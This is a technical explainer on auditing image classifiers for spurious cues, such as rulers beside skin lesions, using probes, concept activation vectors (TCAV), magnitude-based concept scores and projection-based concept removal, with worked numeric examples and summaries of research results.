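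The images used to fit a probe usually can't also serve as the labelled sample, because auditors choose them to include many examples of the cue and a probe does better on the images it was fitted to. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) gives a way to use one random labelled sample for both purposes. The auditor splits the sample into parts and scores each part with a probe fitted on the others. The method's confidence intervals were consistently narrower than those from setting aside some of the labels for training.

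Diagnoses, like cue labels, can be scarce. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) addresses audits in which patients' groups are known but few of their outcomes are confirmed. It fills in the missing outcomes with recalibrated predictions.

### The case for weak proxies

Zhu and colleagues argue that an auditor can do without true group labels altogether, and should even prefer inaccurate predictors when the group is sensitive, because an accurate guess at someone's race or gender invades their privacy. Their method uses three predictors whose mistakes are independent of each other. Suppose three ruler probes each have sensitivity *s* and specificity *c*, and a share *p* of the images contain a ruler. The share of images that all three flag is

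*p* *s*³ + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)³

and similar formulas give the shares flagged by two, one or none. The four shares add up to 1, so they provide three independent equations for the three unknowns *p*, *s* and *c*. The auditor solves them and uses the answers to correct the measured gap. Solving them separately for each prediction that the classifier makes allows the probes' mistakes to depend on that prediction.

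One test used the COMPAS data and three models that predicted race from names, with an average accuracy of 69%. Uncorrected estimates of the gap between the two racial groups in how often a model gave each prediction were off by 41% to 51% of the true gap. Correction reduced this error to between 11% and 31%. A test on CelebA measured the gender gap in a smile classifier's predictions. With a gender predictor weakened to 58% accuracy, correction reduced the error from 78% of the true gap to 20% or 9%, depending on the version of the method. With a predictor of 82% accuracy, one version reduced the error from 7% to 5%, but the other raised it to 21%.

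The CelebA result is weaker evidence than it looks because the predictors' errors were close to independent by design. The researchers weakened one predictor by flipping its labels at random and simulated the other two. Real probes will tend to miss the same faint ruler in a photograph. In the extreme case, three identical probes all flag the same 17% of images. The equations then imply that 17% of the images contain rulers and that the probes make no errors, so the method leaves the wrong gap of 8.9 points unchanged.

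Here, the assumption that the three probes make errors independently replaces manual labels. Awasthi and colleagues prove that without such assumptions, if no image has both a true group label and a true class label, the data can fit a gap of zero and a gap of 100 points equally well. Labelling rulers raises no privacy concern, and doing so for a few hundred images is safer than relying on that assumption.

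### Correct labels and features that go with the cue

Even when the labels are correct, something other than the cue can cause a gap between groups. In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025) examined four image collections in which people had labelled the perceived gender of the person shown. A classifier given only a list of the other objects in each picture guessed the gender correctly 71% to 81% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With only the backgrounds, accuracy was 58% to 66%. The men and women in these collections therefore appear in different surroundings, so a model that responds to the surroundings will seem to respond to gender.

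To measure the effect, the researchers altered the surroundings and recomputed each model's bias score. For models that answer questions about images, the score was the difference in how often the model answered "yes" for men and for women to questions such as whether the person could work independently. For CLIP models, it was the imbalance between men and women among the 1,000 images that best matched a phrase such as "a photo of a doctor". Blacking out 10% of the objects changed the score by an average of 20.1% for the question-answering model LLaVA-OneVision and 16.6% for a CLIP model (ViT-B/32). These changes are relative, so a 20% change would turn a gap of 10 points into 8 or 12.

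The changes varied widely around the averages. For LLaVA-OneVision, the change was 3% on one collection and 35% on another, and slightly blurring the background changed its score on a third by 166%. Masking objects also moved one model from least biased to second most biased in a ranking. Changes in brightness, which is only weakly related to gender in most of the collections, usually had little effect, so editing an image does not by itself change the scores much.

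Hirota and colleagues conclude that current benchmarks capture responses to these other features "rather than" gender bias. That conclusion is stronger than the masking results support, since most of the score usually remained after masking. A black rectangle also makes a picture unnatural, and some very large percentages may arise because the original score was small. Their advice to report both the bias score and how much it changes under such edits is still sound.

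An auditor can also compare similar lesions, for example by checking whether a classifier detects large melanomas less often when there is no ruler beside them. If people have labelled the rulers but a probe has to identify the large lesions, the probe's mistakes affect both the group with rulers and the group without. *Measuring Model Fairness under Noisy Covariates* (Prost, Awasthi and colleagues, 2021) shows that if the probe's precision and recall are at least 95% in both groups, the measured gap is off by at most 10 percentage points, whichever images the probe gets wrong. The error is often much smaller, because mistakes that affect the two groups similarly tend to cancel.

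## How is a model's sensitivity to a concept measured?

An auditor can measure how sensitive a model is to a concept by moving an image's representation a tiny distance along the CAV and computing whether the class score rises or falls. Unlike an error gap, this measurement doesn't require cue labels for the images being tested. Kim and colleagues introduced the method, *Testing with Concept Activation Vectors* (TCAV), together with CAVs. Its result is the share of a class's images whose class score rises. That share can switch from 0 to 1 when the auditor computes the CAV differently, and it doesn't measure how much the scores change.

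### From a derivative to a score

Let *g*(**a**) be the score for one class, such as "malignant", that the rest of the model computes from a representation **a**. Kim and colleagues use the *logit*, the raw score before the model turns its scores into probabilities. If **h** is a CAV of length one, the model's sensitivity to the concept on image *x* is

*S*(*x*) = lim_(ε→0) [*g*(**a**(*x*) + ε**h**) − *g*(**a**(*x*))] / ε = ∇*g*(**a**(*x*)) · **h**

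The gradient ∇*g* lists how fast the class score changes as each neuron's activation increases. Its dot product with **h** is a *directional derivative*, the rate at which the score changes along the concept direction. If the ruler direction is (0.8, 0, 0.6) and the gradient for one photograph is (0.5, −2, 0.3), the sensitivity is 0.4 + 0 + 0.18 = 0.58, so a step of 0.1 along the ruler direction would raise the malignant score by about 0.058.

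The gradient usually differs between images, so Kim and colleagues compute the sensitivity for every image of the class and count the positive values:

TCAV score = (images of the class with *S*(*x*) > 0) / (all images of the class)

If the sensitivity is positive for 170 of 200 malignant images, the TCAV score is 0.85. A score near 1 means that a step towards the concept raises the class score for almost every image. A score near 0 usually means that the step lowers the class score for almost every image. But Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) point out in *α-TCAV* that a sensitivity of exactly zero isn't positive either, so a concept with no effect would also score 0. A score near 0.5 usually means that the concept has no consistent effect, although it could also result from two strong effects in opposite directions. If rulers raised the malignant score for small lesions and lowered it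 for large ones, a collection with equal numbers of both would give 0.5.

The original score uses only images that belong to the class, so the score for "malignant" covers only malignant lesions. A model that treats rulers as a sign of malignancy causes harm when it misclassifies benign lesions, so an auditor would need to compute the same derivatives on benign images as well. The score also measures the change in a class's logit rather than its probability. If a step along the ruler direction raises the malignant logit by 1 and the benign logit by 2, the image counts as positive for "malignant" even though the model now assigns malignancy a lower probability.

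### Testing whether a score could be chance

Any two sets of images yield a CAV, even sets picked at random. To guard against meaningless CAVs, Kim and colleagues keep the concept images fixed and train the CAV many times, typically 500, each time against a new random set of negatives. A meaningful concept should give similar TCAV scores across runs. They apply a two-sided t-test to the scores and discard the concept unless the mean differs significantly from 0.5, with a stricter threshold to correct for multiple tests. In one layer of GoogLeNet, for example, "dotted" scored high for the zebra class but failed the test.

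Researchers often use far fewer runs. *Detecting Concepts*, a textbook chapter, uses 10 random sets of 50 images in its zebra example. The baseline also varies. According to *Best of both worlds* (Schrouff, Baur and colleagues, 2021), the released TCAV code tests against the scores of CAVs trained on random images rather than a fixed 0.5. This test is usually harder to pass because random directions can give widely scattered scores.

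An effect can pass the test without being important. For example, if 500 runs give scores with a mean of 0.53 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error is 0.2/√500, or about 0.009. The mean is then more than three standard errors from 0.5, so it passes, but the concept raises the class score for only 53% of the images on average.

### Comparing related concepts

The CAVs for brown hair and black hair tend to be similar because both include whatever the model computes for hair in general. To separate them, Kim and colleagues train a *relative CAV* on images of one concept against images of the other, instead of against random images. With more than two concepts, they train it on images of one concept against a mixture of the others, such as striped textures against dotted and meshed ones.

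Unlike an ordinary CAV, a relative CAV only measures a concept's effect on the class score compared with another concept's. Suppose that, in a layer with two neurons, brown hair shifts the representation by (3, 1) and black hair by (3, −1), and that the class score is *x*₁ − 0.5*x*₂. Brown hair then raises the class score by 2.5 and black hair raises it by 3.5. The relative direction for brown against black hair is (0, 2), and the derivative of the class score along it is −1. The derivative is negative because brown hair raises the score less than black hair does, even though both raise it. An auditor who reports a relative score therefore has to state which concepts were compared.

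### The original experiments

Kim and colleagues first applied TCAV to GoogLeNet and Inception V3, two ImageNet classifiers from the mid-2010s. Many of the results use relative CAVs. Some findings were unsurprising, such as the importance of red for fire engines and stripes for zebras. Others pointed to bias, such as the high relevance of the "female" concept to the class "apron" and the relevance of one racial group to "ping-pong ball", which was stronger in layers nearer the output. Neither network had gender or race among its classes.

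The apron result is evidence that a direction learned from pictures of women raises the apron score. The researchers didn't compare error rates for men and women, so the result doesn't show that the network fails to detect aprons on men. The direction also may not represent gender. When the researchers ranked pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" direction, the top three were pinstripes, probably because the pictures of CEOs contained suits. A "female" direction could similarly include long hair or particular clothes, and any of these might affect the apron score.

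The ping-pong result has the same limits, but other researchers had already noticed the association between ping-pong balls and race by inspecting images, and TCAV quantified it. The dumbbell result also confirmed an earlier observation that computer-generated images designed to activate a "dumbbell" neuron showed an arm holding the weight. With only 30 search-engine pictures for each concept, TCAV ranked "arms" as more important to the dumbbell class than the other concepts tested. An auditor would still have to test the network on photographs of dumbbells lying on the floor to learn whether it can recognize them without an arm.

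#### Captions with a known answer

In those examples nobody knew how much the networks relied on each concept. Kim and colleagues therefore built a dataset of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written in each picture. They trained four networks, each with a different chance that a random word had replaced the correct caption. They then tested each network on pictures without captions, where it should do well only if it had learned to recognise the objects rather than rely on the captions.

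All four networks still recognised cabs without captions, and the TCAV score for the cab itself was high in all four. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose as the captions in training became less reliable, and so did the TCAV score for the cucumber. This is the best evidence in the original work that TCAV can distinguish a model that uses a shortcut from one that doesn't. But it covers three classes and one artificial cue. The test without captions also measures whether a network can recognise the object without a caption, not how much a caption adds when present.

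A later variant, in *Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024), was less favourable to TCAV. Networks were trained on images of zebras, taxis and cucumbers, with tags (coloured squares containing a letter) on 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the images. They were then tested on 200 images per class with the wrong tag, such as a cucumber with the taxi's "T". Accuracy fell as the share of tagged training images rose, fastest for cucumbers, which the networks mostly mistook for taxis. In the network trained without tags, the TCAV scores were correctly high for objects and not for tags. In the other networks they were high for both, even where the drop in accuracy showed that the tag mattered much more. TCAV could detect that the networks had learned the tags, but not whether the tags or the objects mattered more.

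#### Saliency maps and human readers

The usual alternative was a *saliency map*, which highlights the pixels that most affect a prediction. Kim and colleagues showed 50 online workers pictures from the caption experiment with their saliency maps. The maps were of two kinds and came from the networks trained with fully reliable and fully unreliable captions. The workers rated how important the object and the caption were to the network. They identified the more important one 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right.

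This is good evidence that people can't easily tell from such maps whether a model relies on a cue. It doesn't show that they would do better with TCAV scores, because the workers never saw any. Schrouff and colleagues later tested concept scores directly, though with a score that uses magnitude. They asked 78 machine-learning researchers and practitioners to predict whether a network would label each of 40 images "zebra". Participants were right 69% of the time without explanations, 65% with concept scores for the class as a whole, and 82% when they also saw concept scores for each image. Many of the images were deliberately unusual, which puts class-wide scores at a disadvantage. Still, an auditor shouldn't expect a class-wide score to show how a model will label a particular photograph.

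#### Diabetic retinopathy

The original medical test used a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe) based on photographs of the retina. For grade 4, the TCAV scores were high for the signs doctors use and low for an unrelated sign. For grade 1, they were also fairly high for a kind of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher grade. The model often mistook grade 1 for grade 2, and the doctor the researchers consulted said she would like to tell it to give these aneurysms less weight at grade 1.

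The aneurysms are a real sign of disease, so this correlation isn't spurious, unlike the one between rulers and melanoma. A doctor can use TCAV in this way to find where a model disagrees with medical practice. The researchers didn't change the model or the images to test whether the aneurysms cause the grading errors.

### How the choice of direction can reverse the result

The two-neuron ruler example shows why the CAV's direction matters. The filter direction (1, −1) detects the ruler better, while the pattern direction (1, 0) describes the ruler's effect.

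Suppose the malignant score is *x*₁ + 2*x*₂, and adding a ruler raises it by 1. The gradient is (1, 2) for every photograph, so the derivative along the pattern is 1 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 1, and the TCAV score is 1. The derivative along the filter is 1 × 1 + 2 × (−1) = −1, so the TCAV score is 0. An auditor who used the filter, which is the better detector, would wrongly conclude that rulers make the model less likely to call a lesion malignant. Scaling the filter to length one changes the derivative to −0.71, which is still negative.

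The error arises because a step along the filter also lowers *x*₂. How much that matters depends on how the model uses *x*₂:

| Malignant score | Real effect of a ruler | Derivative along the filter (1, −1) | Derivative along the pattern (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ + 2*x*₂ | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| *x*₂ | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| *x*₁ − *x*₂ | +1 | +2 | +1 |

In the middle row, the model ignores rulers, but the derivative along the filter is negative. Pahde and colleagues built a similar example with a linear model that was completely insensitive to a concept. The derivative along the filter changed with the direction of the unrelated variation in the data, while the derivative along the pattern stayed at zero.

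Another test used networks trained to classify cartoon birds. A network that has learned these classes must use the body parts that define them, so the TCAV score should be far from 0.5. At the last convolutional layer, pattern directions gave the largest possible distance from 0.5 in all three networks, while filters did so in only one. However, this distance doesn't show which side of 0.5 a score falls on, so a direction with the wrong sign for every image would also reach the maximum.

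The pattern can also mislead. If photographs with rulers are brighter by 1 on average, the pattern becomes (2, 1). The derivative of the score *x*₁ + 2*x*₂ along the pattern is then 4 instead of 1. For a model that uses only *x*₂, the derivative is 1 instead of 0, so the auditor would attribute an effect of brightness to rulers. The filter is still (1, −1), so it gives the same wrong derivatives as before. Balanced or paired example images avoid the pattern's error.

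### Counting signs

Even with the right direction, TCAV discards the size of each derivative. Kim and colleagues say so themselves and suggest that other measures could use it. Here are invented derivatives of the malignant score for two cues on the same four images:

| Cue | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | TCAV score | Mean derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
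| Ink | 4 | 4 | 4 | −0.4 | 0.75 | 2.9 |

The ruler gets the highest possible score although its effect is negligible. Ink has a far larger effect on every image but a lower score, because of one small negative value.

Schrouff and colleagues found the same problem in a network they trained to tell vertical bars from horizontal ones. The bars were red or green at random, so colour did not help with the task. The network classified every test image correctly, but its layers still encoded colour, and TCAV showed a significant effect of colour in two of the three layers. The derivatives for colour were smaller than those for orientation.

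#### When the score can only be 0 or 1

In many networks, including the standard versions of ResNet, Inception and DenseNet, a linear classifier computes the class scores directly from the last representation. Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026), in *E-TCAV*, prove that the TCAV score carries very little information there. If the class score is

*g*(**a**) = **w** · **a** + *b*

then the gradient is **w** for every image, and the sensitivity is always **w** · **h**. The TCAV score is 1 if that product is positive and 0 if it isn't. The images play no part in the result, so an auditor can compute it from the weights alone, without running the model on the class's images. The two-neuron example is a case of this, which is why its scores were exactly 0 and 1.

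An average over repeated runs can still fall between 0 and 1, but it then gives the share of runs that scored 1, not the share of images whose class score rises. Aslam and colleagues tested how neckties affect a classifier that separates blond from non-blond hair in CelebA. At the last block of Inception V3, which is followed only by average pooling and the linear classifier, SVM directions gave a mean score of 0.533 for the non-blond class over 30 runs, with a standard deviation of 0.507. Those figures are possible only if 16 runs scored 1 and 14 scored 0. In each run, the SVM direction raised the class score for all images or for none, and its effect changed sign between runs. The pattern direction gave a score of 1 in all 30 runs.

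### Measures that use magnitude

The simplest remedy is to average the derivatives instead of counting their signs. In the table above, this correctly puts ink far ahead of the ruler. At the last layer, it also keeps the size of **w** · **h** as well as its sign. But a derivative's size depends on the scale of the activations, so a mean of 3 in one layer and 0.3 in another doesn't imply that the concept matters ten times as much in the first.

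Some scores avoid the problem of scale but again don't show the size of the effect. Captum's *Concept-based Interpretability*, part of a software library's documentation, defines a "magnitude score" as the sum of the positive derivatives divided by the sum of the absolute values of all the derivatives. Ink scores 12/12.4, or 0.97, but the ruler still scores 1, because dividing by the total removes the difference between a weak effect and a strong one.

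Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller (2018), in *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology*, address concepts that vary by degree, such as the size of cell nuclei. They fit a linear regression that predicts the measured quantity from the activations and use its weights as the direction. The importance of the concept is then

*Br* = *R*² × (mean of the sensitivities / their standard deviation)

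where *R*² is the share of the variation in the concept that the regression explains. They divide the results by the largest absolute value, so the concepts under comparison fall between −1 and 1.

In a network that detects breast cancer in tissue images, both *Br* and TCAV showed that the contrast within nuclei pushed predictions towards "tumour". Their results differed for the Euler coefficient, a shape measure that the regression could not predict consistently. It was significant in TCAV's test (p = 0.01), but its *Br* was close to zero (p = 1.0). The *R*² term therefore helps to screen out concepts that the layer doesn't encode. But *Br* also divides the mean derivative by its standard deviation, so a small derivative can score highly if it is consistent across images. A derivative of about 0.01 on every image would give a very large ratio, even though the concept had little effect on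 the predictions.

#### From a tiny step to the whole effect

A derivative measures the effect of an infinitesimal step, which can be misleading when the model is already confident. Suppose the probability of malignancy is 1/(1 + e^−*z*), and a ruler raises *z* from −3 to 5, which raises the probability from 5% to 99%. With the ruler present, however, the derivative of the probability with respect to *z* is only 0.007. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) addresses this by moving the representation a fixed distance along the CAV and comparing the outputs before and after.

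Schrouff and colleagues instead add up the derivatives along a path. Their *integrated conceptual sensitivity* (ICS) starts from a baseline representation **a**′ that stands for missing information, such as the representation of a black image:

ICS = [(**a** − **a**′) · **h**] × (average of ∇*g* · **h** along the straight line from **a**′ to **a**)

Here *g* is the model's output for the class, and the term in square brackets is how far the image lies from the baseline in the concept direction. The baseline can be the image's own representation with an amount λ of the concept removed, **a**′ = **a** − λ**h**. The formula then reduces to *g*(**a**) − *g*(**a**′), the change in output from removing the concept. In the ruler example that change is 0.95, because the path covers the steep part of the curve. The class-wide score is the average over the class's images.

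In the experiment with coloured bars, ICS was correctly close to zero for colour and about 50 percentage points in either direction for orientation. On ImageNet's "basketball" class, sign counting gave a score of 1 to the ball, hoop, floor and jersey, 0.91 to perceived race and 0.85 to perceived gender. ICS ranked the ball first and the hoop second, and its values for perceived race and gender were indistinguishable from those of CAVs trained on shuffled labels.

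Those results suggest that sign counting exaggerated the effects of race and gender, but Schrouff and colleagues warn that the results don't prove the model is unbiased. The probes for the game-related concepts were about 99% accurate, while the one for race was only 75% accurate, and a poorly estimated direction can make a real effect look small. On the coloured bars, the gap in ICS between relevant and irrelevant concepts shrank from 45% to 15% when the researchers cut the training examples from 30 to 0.1 per neuron. A low ICS is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores a concept when the probe is trained on a few hundred examples in a layer of several thousand neurons.

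Integration doesn't correct for a wrong direction either. Removing one unit of the pattern (1, 0) lowers the malignant score *x*₁ + 2*x*₂ by 1, as removing a real ruler would, but removing one unit of the filter (1, −1) raises it by 1.

#### Explaining single images

De Santis and colleagues combine integrated gradients with a CAV in another way. They compute how much each part of a layer contributes to the class score, then weight the contributions by how strongly each channel is associated with the concept and by where the concept appears in the image. When a network misclassified an ox as a dalmatian, the concept "spotted" accounted for more than half of the dalmatian score. In a classifier trained to predict perceived gender on CelebA, lipstick and beards both contributed substantially. An auditor can use such results to choose which photographs to inspect more closely, such as those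 of men wearing lipstick.

In the experiment with lettered tags, these attributions followed the networks' accuracy much better than TCAV scores did. As the networks came to depend on the "T" tag, the tag's attribution rose and the cucumber's fell. But the method keeps only evidence in favour of a class, so it can miss a model's reliance on the absence of a cue. The network trained entirely on tagged images classified any image without a "C" or a "T" as a zebra, whether or not it had a "Z". The attribution for "Z" was correctly close to zero, but the researchers had to test images without tags to discover this rule.

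## Does a cue that can be read from a model also drive its predictions?

A cue that can be read from a model does not necessarily drive its predictions. A layer can encode a cue that the rest of the model does not use, and a probe that seems to detect the cue may partly detect something else, such as the diagnosis. To show that a model relies on a cue, an auditor has to change the cue and see whether the predictions change. The auditor can edit the image or the model's internal representation, but either edit can give a wrong answer.

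### Information that a model carries but may not use

Research on chest X-rays shows how hard it is to tell whether a model uses information it carries. An earlier study found that a new output layer could recognise patients' self-reported race from the representation of a network trained to detect disease, and concluded that such networks are likely to use racial cues in their decisions. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2021) repeated the test on CheXpert with four networks, two of which had never been trained on X-rays. The table gives the AUC for recognising each group.

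| What the network learned from | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays of all patients, to detect disease | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| X-rays of White patients only, to detect disease | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Nothing (random weights) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The ImageNet network can't have learned to use race in diagnosis, yet race is as easy to read from it as from the disease networks. The probe's accuracy therefore comes mostly from the X-rays and from general image features that preserve information about race. That accuracy doesn't show that training on disease led the network to detect race.

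Glocker and colleagues also trained a joint network to predict disease, race and sex together. The disease network, when given a new output layer, recognised race much less well than the joint network did, with an average AUC about 0.17 lower. Disease and race varied along largely separate directions in the joint network, while plots of the disease network's representation showed no obvious grouping by race.

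These results are weaker evidence that the disease network does not use race. The plots show only the directions in which the representation varies most, and an output layer can give a large weight to a direction in which the representation varies little. Some statistical tests also found associations between race and the network's outputs. After the researchers resampled the test images to balance the racial groups and control for age and disease rates, the network was still worse at detecting pleural effusion, or fluid around the lungs, in Black patients. That gap could come from reliance on race, errors in the diagnosis labels, or the small number of Black patients, who account for 7% of the scans.

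### Probes that read a correlated feature

A probe may use a correlated feature when the concept itself is hard to read. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that this can happen even when the concept's own features allow perfect accuracy. They studied text models, but the proof applies to any vector representation that meets its conditions.

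Four photographs are enough to show the effect. The first activation tracks malignancy and the second tracks rulers:

| Photograph | Malignancy activation, *x*₁ | Ruler activation, *x*₂ | *x*₁ + *x*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant, faint ruler | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Benign, prominent ruler | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| Benign, no ruler | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Malignant, no ruler | 1 | −3 | −2 |

The second activation alone separates the photographs with rulers from those without, and the nearest photographs are at a distance of 1 from the boundary. But an SVM maximizes this distance, and the direction (1, 1) puts every photograph at a distance of 2/√2, or about 1.41. The SVM therefore gives malignancy as much weight as rulers, although this does not improve accuracy. Logistic regression without a penalty approaches the same direction if training continues long enough.

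Each combination of ruler and diagnosis appears once here, so balancing the counts doesn't prevent the problem. The problem comes from the examples nearest the boundary, where the only faint ruler is beside a malignant lesion. Adding a benign lesion with an equally faint ruler at (−1, 1) and a malignant lesion without a ruler at (1, −1) would turn the SVM's direction to (0, 1), which has no malignancy component. An auditor should therefore look for difficult examples of every combination.

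Rane and colleagues trained a VGG16 on images of skin lesions without the black circle that a microscope leaves, so the network could not learn the circle as a shortcut. They then audited the network repeatedly, each time on images in which more of the melanomas appeared with the circle, raising the correlation between the two from 0.30 to 0.94. Although the network never changed, the circle's share of the linear probe's total importance, which was divided among nine artifacts and nine diagnoses, rose to as much as 12%.

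Their own method, ICON, estimates how much of a layer's variation each concept explains after accounting for the other concepts and the diagnosis. It attributed less than 1% of the variation in the last two layers to the circle throughout. In networks trained with the circle on 0% to 90% of the melanomas, the circle's share of the variation in the output rose from about zero to 43%.

When two correlated concepts explain the same variation equally well, ICON assigns it to the one that contributes more strongly. This reduces false alarms, but it could hide a cue if the model relies on the weaker concept. ICON is also purely observational, so Rane and colleagues recommend checking its findings with other tests. A network that never learned a cue as a shortcut may still react to it, for instance because a black circle resembles the dark corners in its training images.

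### Editing the image

An auditor can add a cue to an image or remove it, then compare the model's predictions before and after the edit. Adding a ruler shows whether the ruler is enough to change the prediction, while removing one shows whether the prediction depended on it. The two tests can give different results. If either a ruler or an ink mark is enough to make a model predict malignancy, removing the ruler from a photograph that has both may not change the prediction.

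The comparison assumes that the edit affects the model only through the cue. Covering a ruler with a black rectangle removes the ruler but adds the rectangle, which the model may use as another cue. *Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026) describes similar problems with other ways of hiding a region. Painting it white also leaves an unnatural flat patch, and blurring it removes fine detail but mostly keeps its average colour. Rotating the hue changes only colour, so a ruler would keep its shape and tick marks.

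A control edit helps to separate the effect of removing a ruler from the effect of painting over part of the image. If painting out rulers lowers the average predicted probability of malignancy by 12 percentage points, and painting over equally large strips of bare skin lowers it by 9, most of the drop is due to the painting itself.

Tokas and colleagues automate the masking test so that it needs no manual labels and no access to the model's internals:

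1. Turn a phrase such as "a photo of a person smiling" into a vector with SigLIP, and find the 50 images that match it best.
2. In each image, select the patches whose match with the phrase is more than 1.5 standard deviations above the average, usually about 7% of them.
3. Hide those patches in seven ways, and keep the version that changes SigLIP's representation most nearly in the concept's direction.
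4. Subtract the model's prediction for the masked image from its prediction for the original, and average the differences.

The final score is this average divided by the standard deviation of the differences, so a weak but consistent effect can rank above a strong but variable one. The method also depends on SigLIP to find the concept and works only for concepts that occupy part of the picture, so it can't hide lighting or a patient's age.

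#### Cues that nobody can edit

Some cues are spread throughout an image or have no known visual form, so researchers have to compare existing images, as Rane and colleagues did with a network that estimates age from brain scans. A linear probe ranked employment status and sex highest after age itself, but ICON attributed about 77% of the variation in the output to age and less than 1% to the other concepts combined.

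The researchers checked eight concepts. For six of them, they could build a test set outside the training distribution and compare the network's error on it with its error on a matched control set. None of the six changed the error significantly. The largest average change was 0.07 years, against a typical error of 2.89 years.

They also tested whether the predictions still depended on each concept when age and the other seven concepts were held constant. Only the date of the scan, reaction time and frequency of alcohol use passed, and these were ICON's top three after age. Employment status, sex and household income, which only the probe had ranked highly, passed neither check, although no unusual test set could be built for employment.

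A concept that passes the second check isn't necessarily a shortcut. Alcohol use may affect the brain, and if it does, a network that detects brain ageing should give different predictions for heavy drinkers. The check also can't rule out that the predictions depend on an unrecorded property that varies with the concept.

Another check is to retrain the model on a subsample in which the cue no longer correlates with the label. Rane and colleagues did this for sex with a network that distinguished binge drinkers from other people by their brain scans. Accuracy fell from 60.0% to 53.3%, where guessing would give 50%. This suggests that sex accounted for most of the original network's advantage over guessing, but the evidence is indirect because the retrained network is a different model.

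### Editing the representation

An auditor with access to the model's activations can remove a concept direction without changing the image. If **a** is a representation and **h** is a CAV of length one, the projected representation is

**a**′ = **a** − (**h** · **a**)**h**

The subtraction sets the score along **h** to zero and leaves everything at right angles to **h** unchanged. With the ruler direction (0.8, 0, 0.6), a photograph at (2, 0.5, 1) has a score of 2.2, and the subtraction moves it to (0.24, 0.5, −0.32). The auditor then runs the remaining layers and compares the predictions with and without the subtraction.

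This test assumes that **h** represents only the ruler and that a score of zero means "no ruler". The second assumption often fails. A photograph without a ruler may score 0.7, so projection changes its representation too, possibly into one unlike that of any real photograph.

#### When projection creates the reliance it is meant to reveal

The four photographs above show the effect of projecting out the wrong direction. Suppose a classifier uses only the malignancy activation, *x*₁, and classifies all four correctly. Projecting out the SVM's direction, (1, 1), replaces *x*₁ with (*x*₁ − *x*₂)/2. The malignant lesion with a faint ruler and the benign lesion without one now both score 0, so the classifier can't separate them. The other malignant lesion has the same malignancy activation as the first but scores 2, because its ruler activation is different.

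The classifier did not use rulers until the projection mixed the two activations, but an auditor would see accuracy fall and might conclude that it had relied on them all along. Kumar and colleagues direct this criticism at *amnesic probing*, which treats a drop in accuracy after projection as evidence that the model used the cue.

Some methods repeat the process, fitting a new probe to what remains and projecting again. With two neurons, a second projection in the remaining direction would leave nothing. Kumar and colleagues tested repeated projection on three text tasks and a synthetic one. They found that it removed more of the task's features as the correlation between task and concept grew, and eventually the classifier could only guess. When they began with a classifier that didn't use the concept, projection either made it use the concept or lowered its accuracy, regardless of the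 correlation.

#### Side effects and success in SwordBench

Zaigrajew and colleagues measured both the side effects of projection and how well it worked. *Collateral damage* is the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on images that don't contain the concept, and is ideally zero. *Steering disparity* is the share of the accuracy lost to a cue that projection doesn't restore. If a classifier is right on 90% of clean photographs, 50% of watermarked ones and 78% of watermarked ones after projection, the disparity is (90 − 78)/(90 − 50), or 0.3. A value of 0 means complete recovery, and 1 means none.

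The second measure needs pairs of images with and without the cue, so Zaigrajew and colleagues used artificial watermarks, such as the word "husky" over pictures of cats. The table shows the damage with DINOv2 and the disparity with SigLIP.

| Direction | Damage, CelebA | Damage, ISIC | Disparity, "husky" on cats | Disparity, "church" on goldfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 0.02 | 1.55 | 0.39 | 0.69 |
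| Logistic regression | 0.35 | 2.30 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Difference of means | 15.3 | 9.02 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| AurA | 0.62 | 6.13 | 0.11 | 0.49 |
| AurA on SAE features | 0.01 | 1.23 | 0.24 | 0.66 |
| LAT | 2.77 | 9.96 | 0.04 | 0.15 |

The CelebA classifier predicts perceived gender, which correlates with many of the other attributes. The difference-of-means direction for moustaches therefore partly encodes gender, and projecting it out removes information the classifier needs for its prediction. The ISIC averages are again much less certain, with a margin of 2.26 points for the SVM and 6.67 for the difference of means.

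Low damage can also mean that projection barely affected the classifier. AurA on SAE features had the lowest damage on CelebA, but its directions for different attributes were almost identical, with an average maximum cosine similarity of 1.00, so they can't separately represent hats, smiles and moustaches. Zaigrajew and colleagues couldn't measure recovery on CelebA because the dataset has no pairs of photographs that differ in only one attribute. The SVM's damage of 0.02 therefore shows that projection was harmless to the gender classifier, but not that it removed the concepts' influence.

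A direction's accuracy at detecting a cue is a poor guide to how well it removes that cue. On the watermarks, the SVM recovered 61% and 31% of the lost accuracy, while the difference of means recovered 89% and 81%. LAT recovered the most on cats and tied for the most on goldfish, although it detected the watermarks poorly, with F1 scores of 0.51 and 0.54.

#### Why the two measures disagree

The earlier example with two neurons shows how the same trade-off can arise. Both neurons respond to brightness, and a ruler raises only the first. The filter direction is (1, −1) and the pattern direction is (1, 0). If the malignant score is *x*₁ + 2*x*₂, projection has these effects on two equally bright photographs:

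| Photograph | Representation | Original score | Score without the filter direction | Score without the pattern direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler | (3, 2) | 7 | 7.5 | 4 |
| No ruler | (2, 2) | 6 | 6 | 4 |

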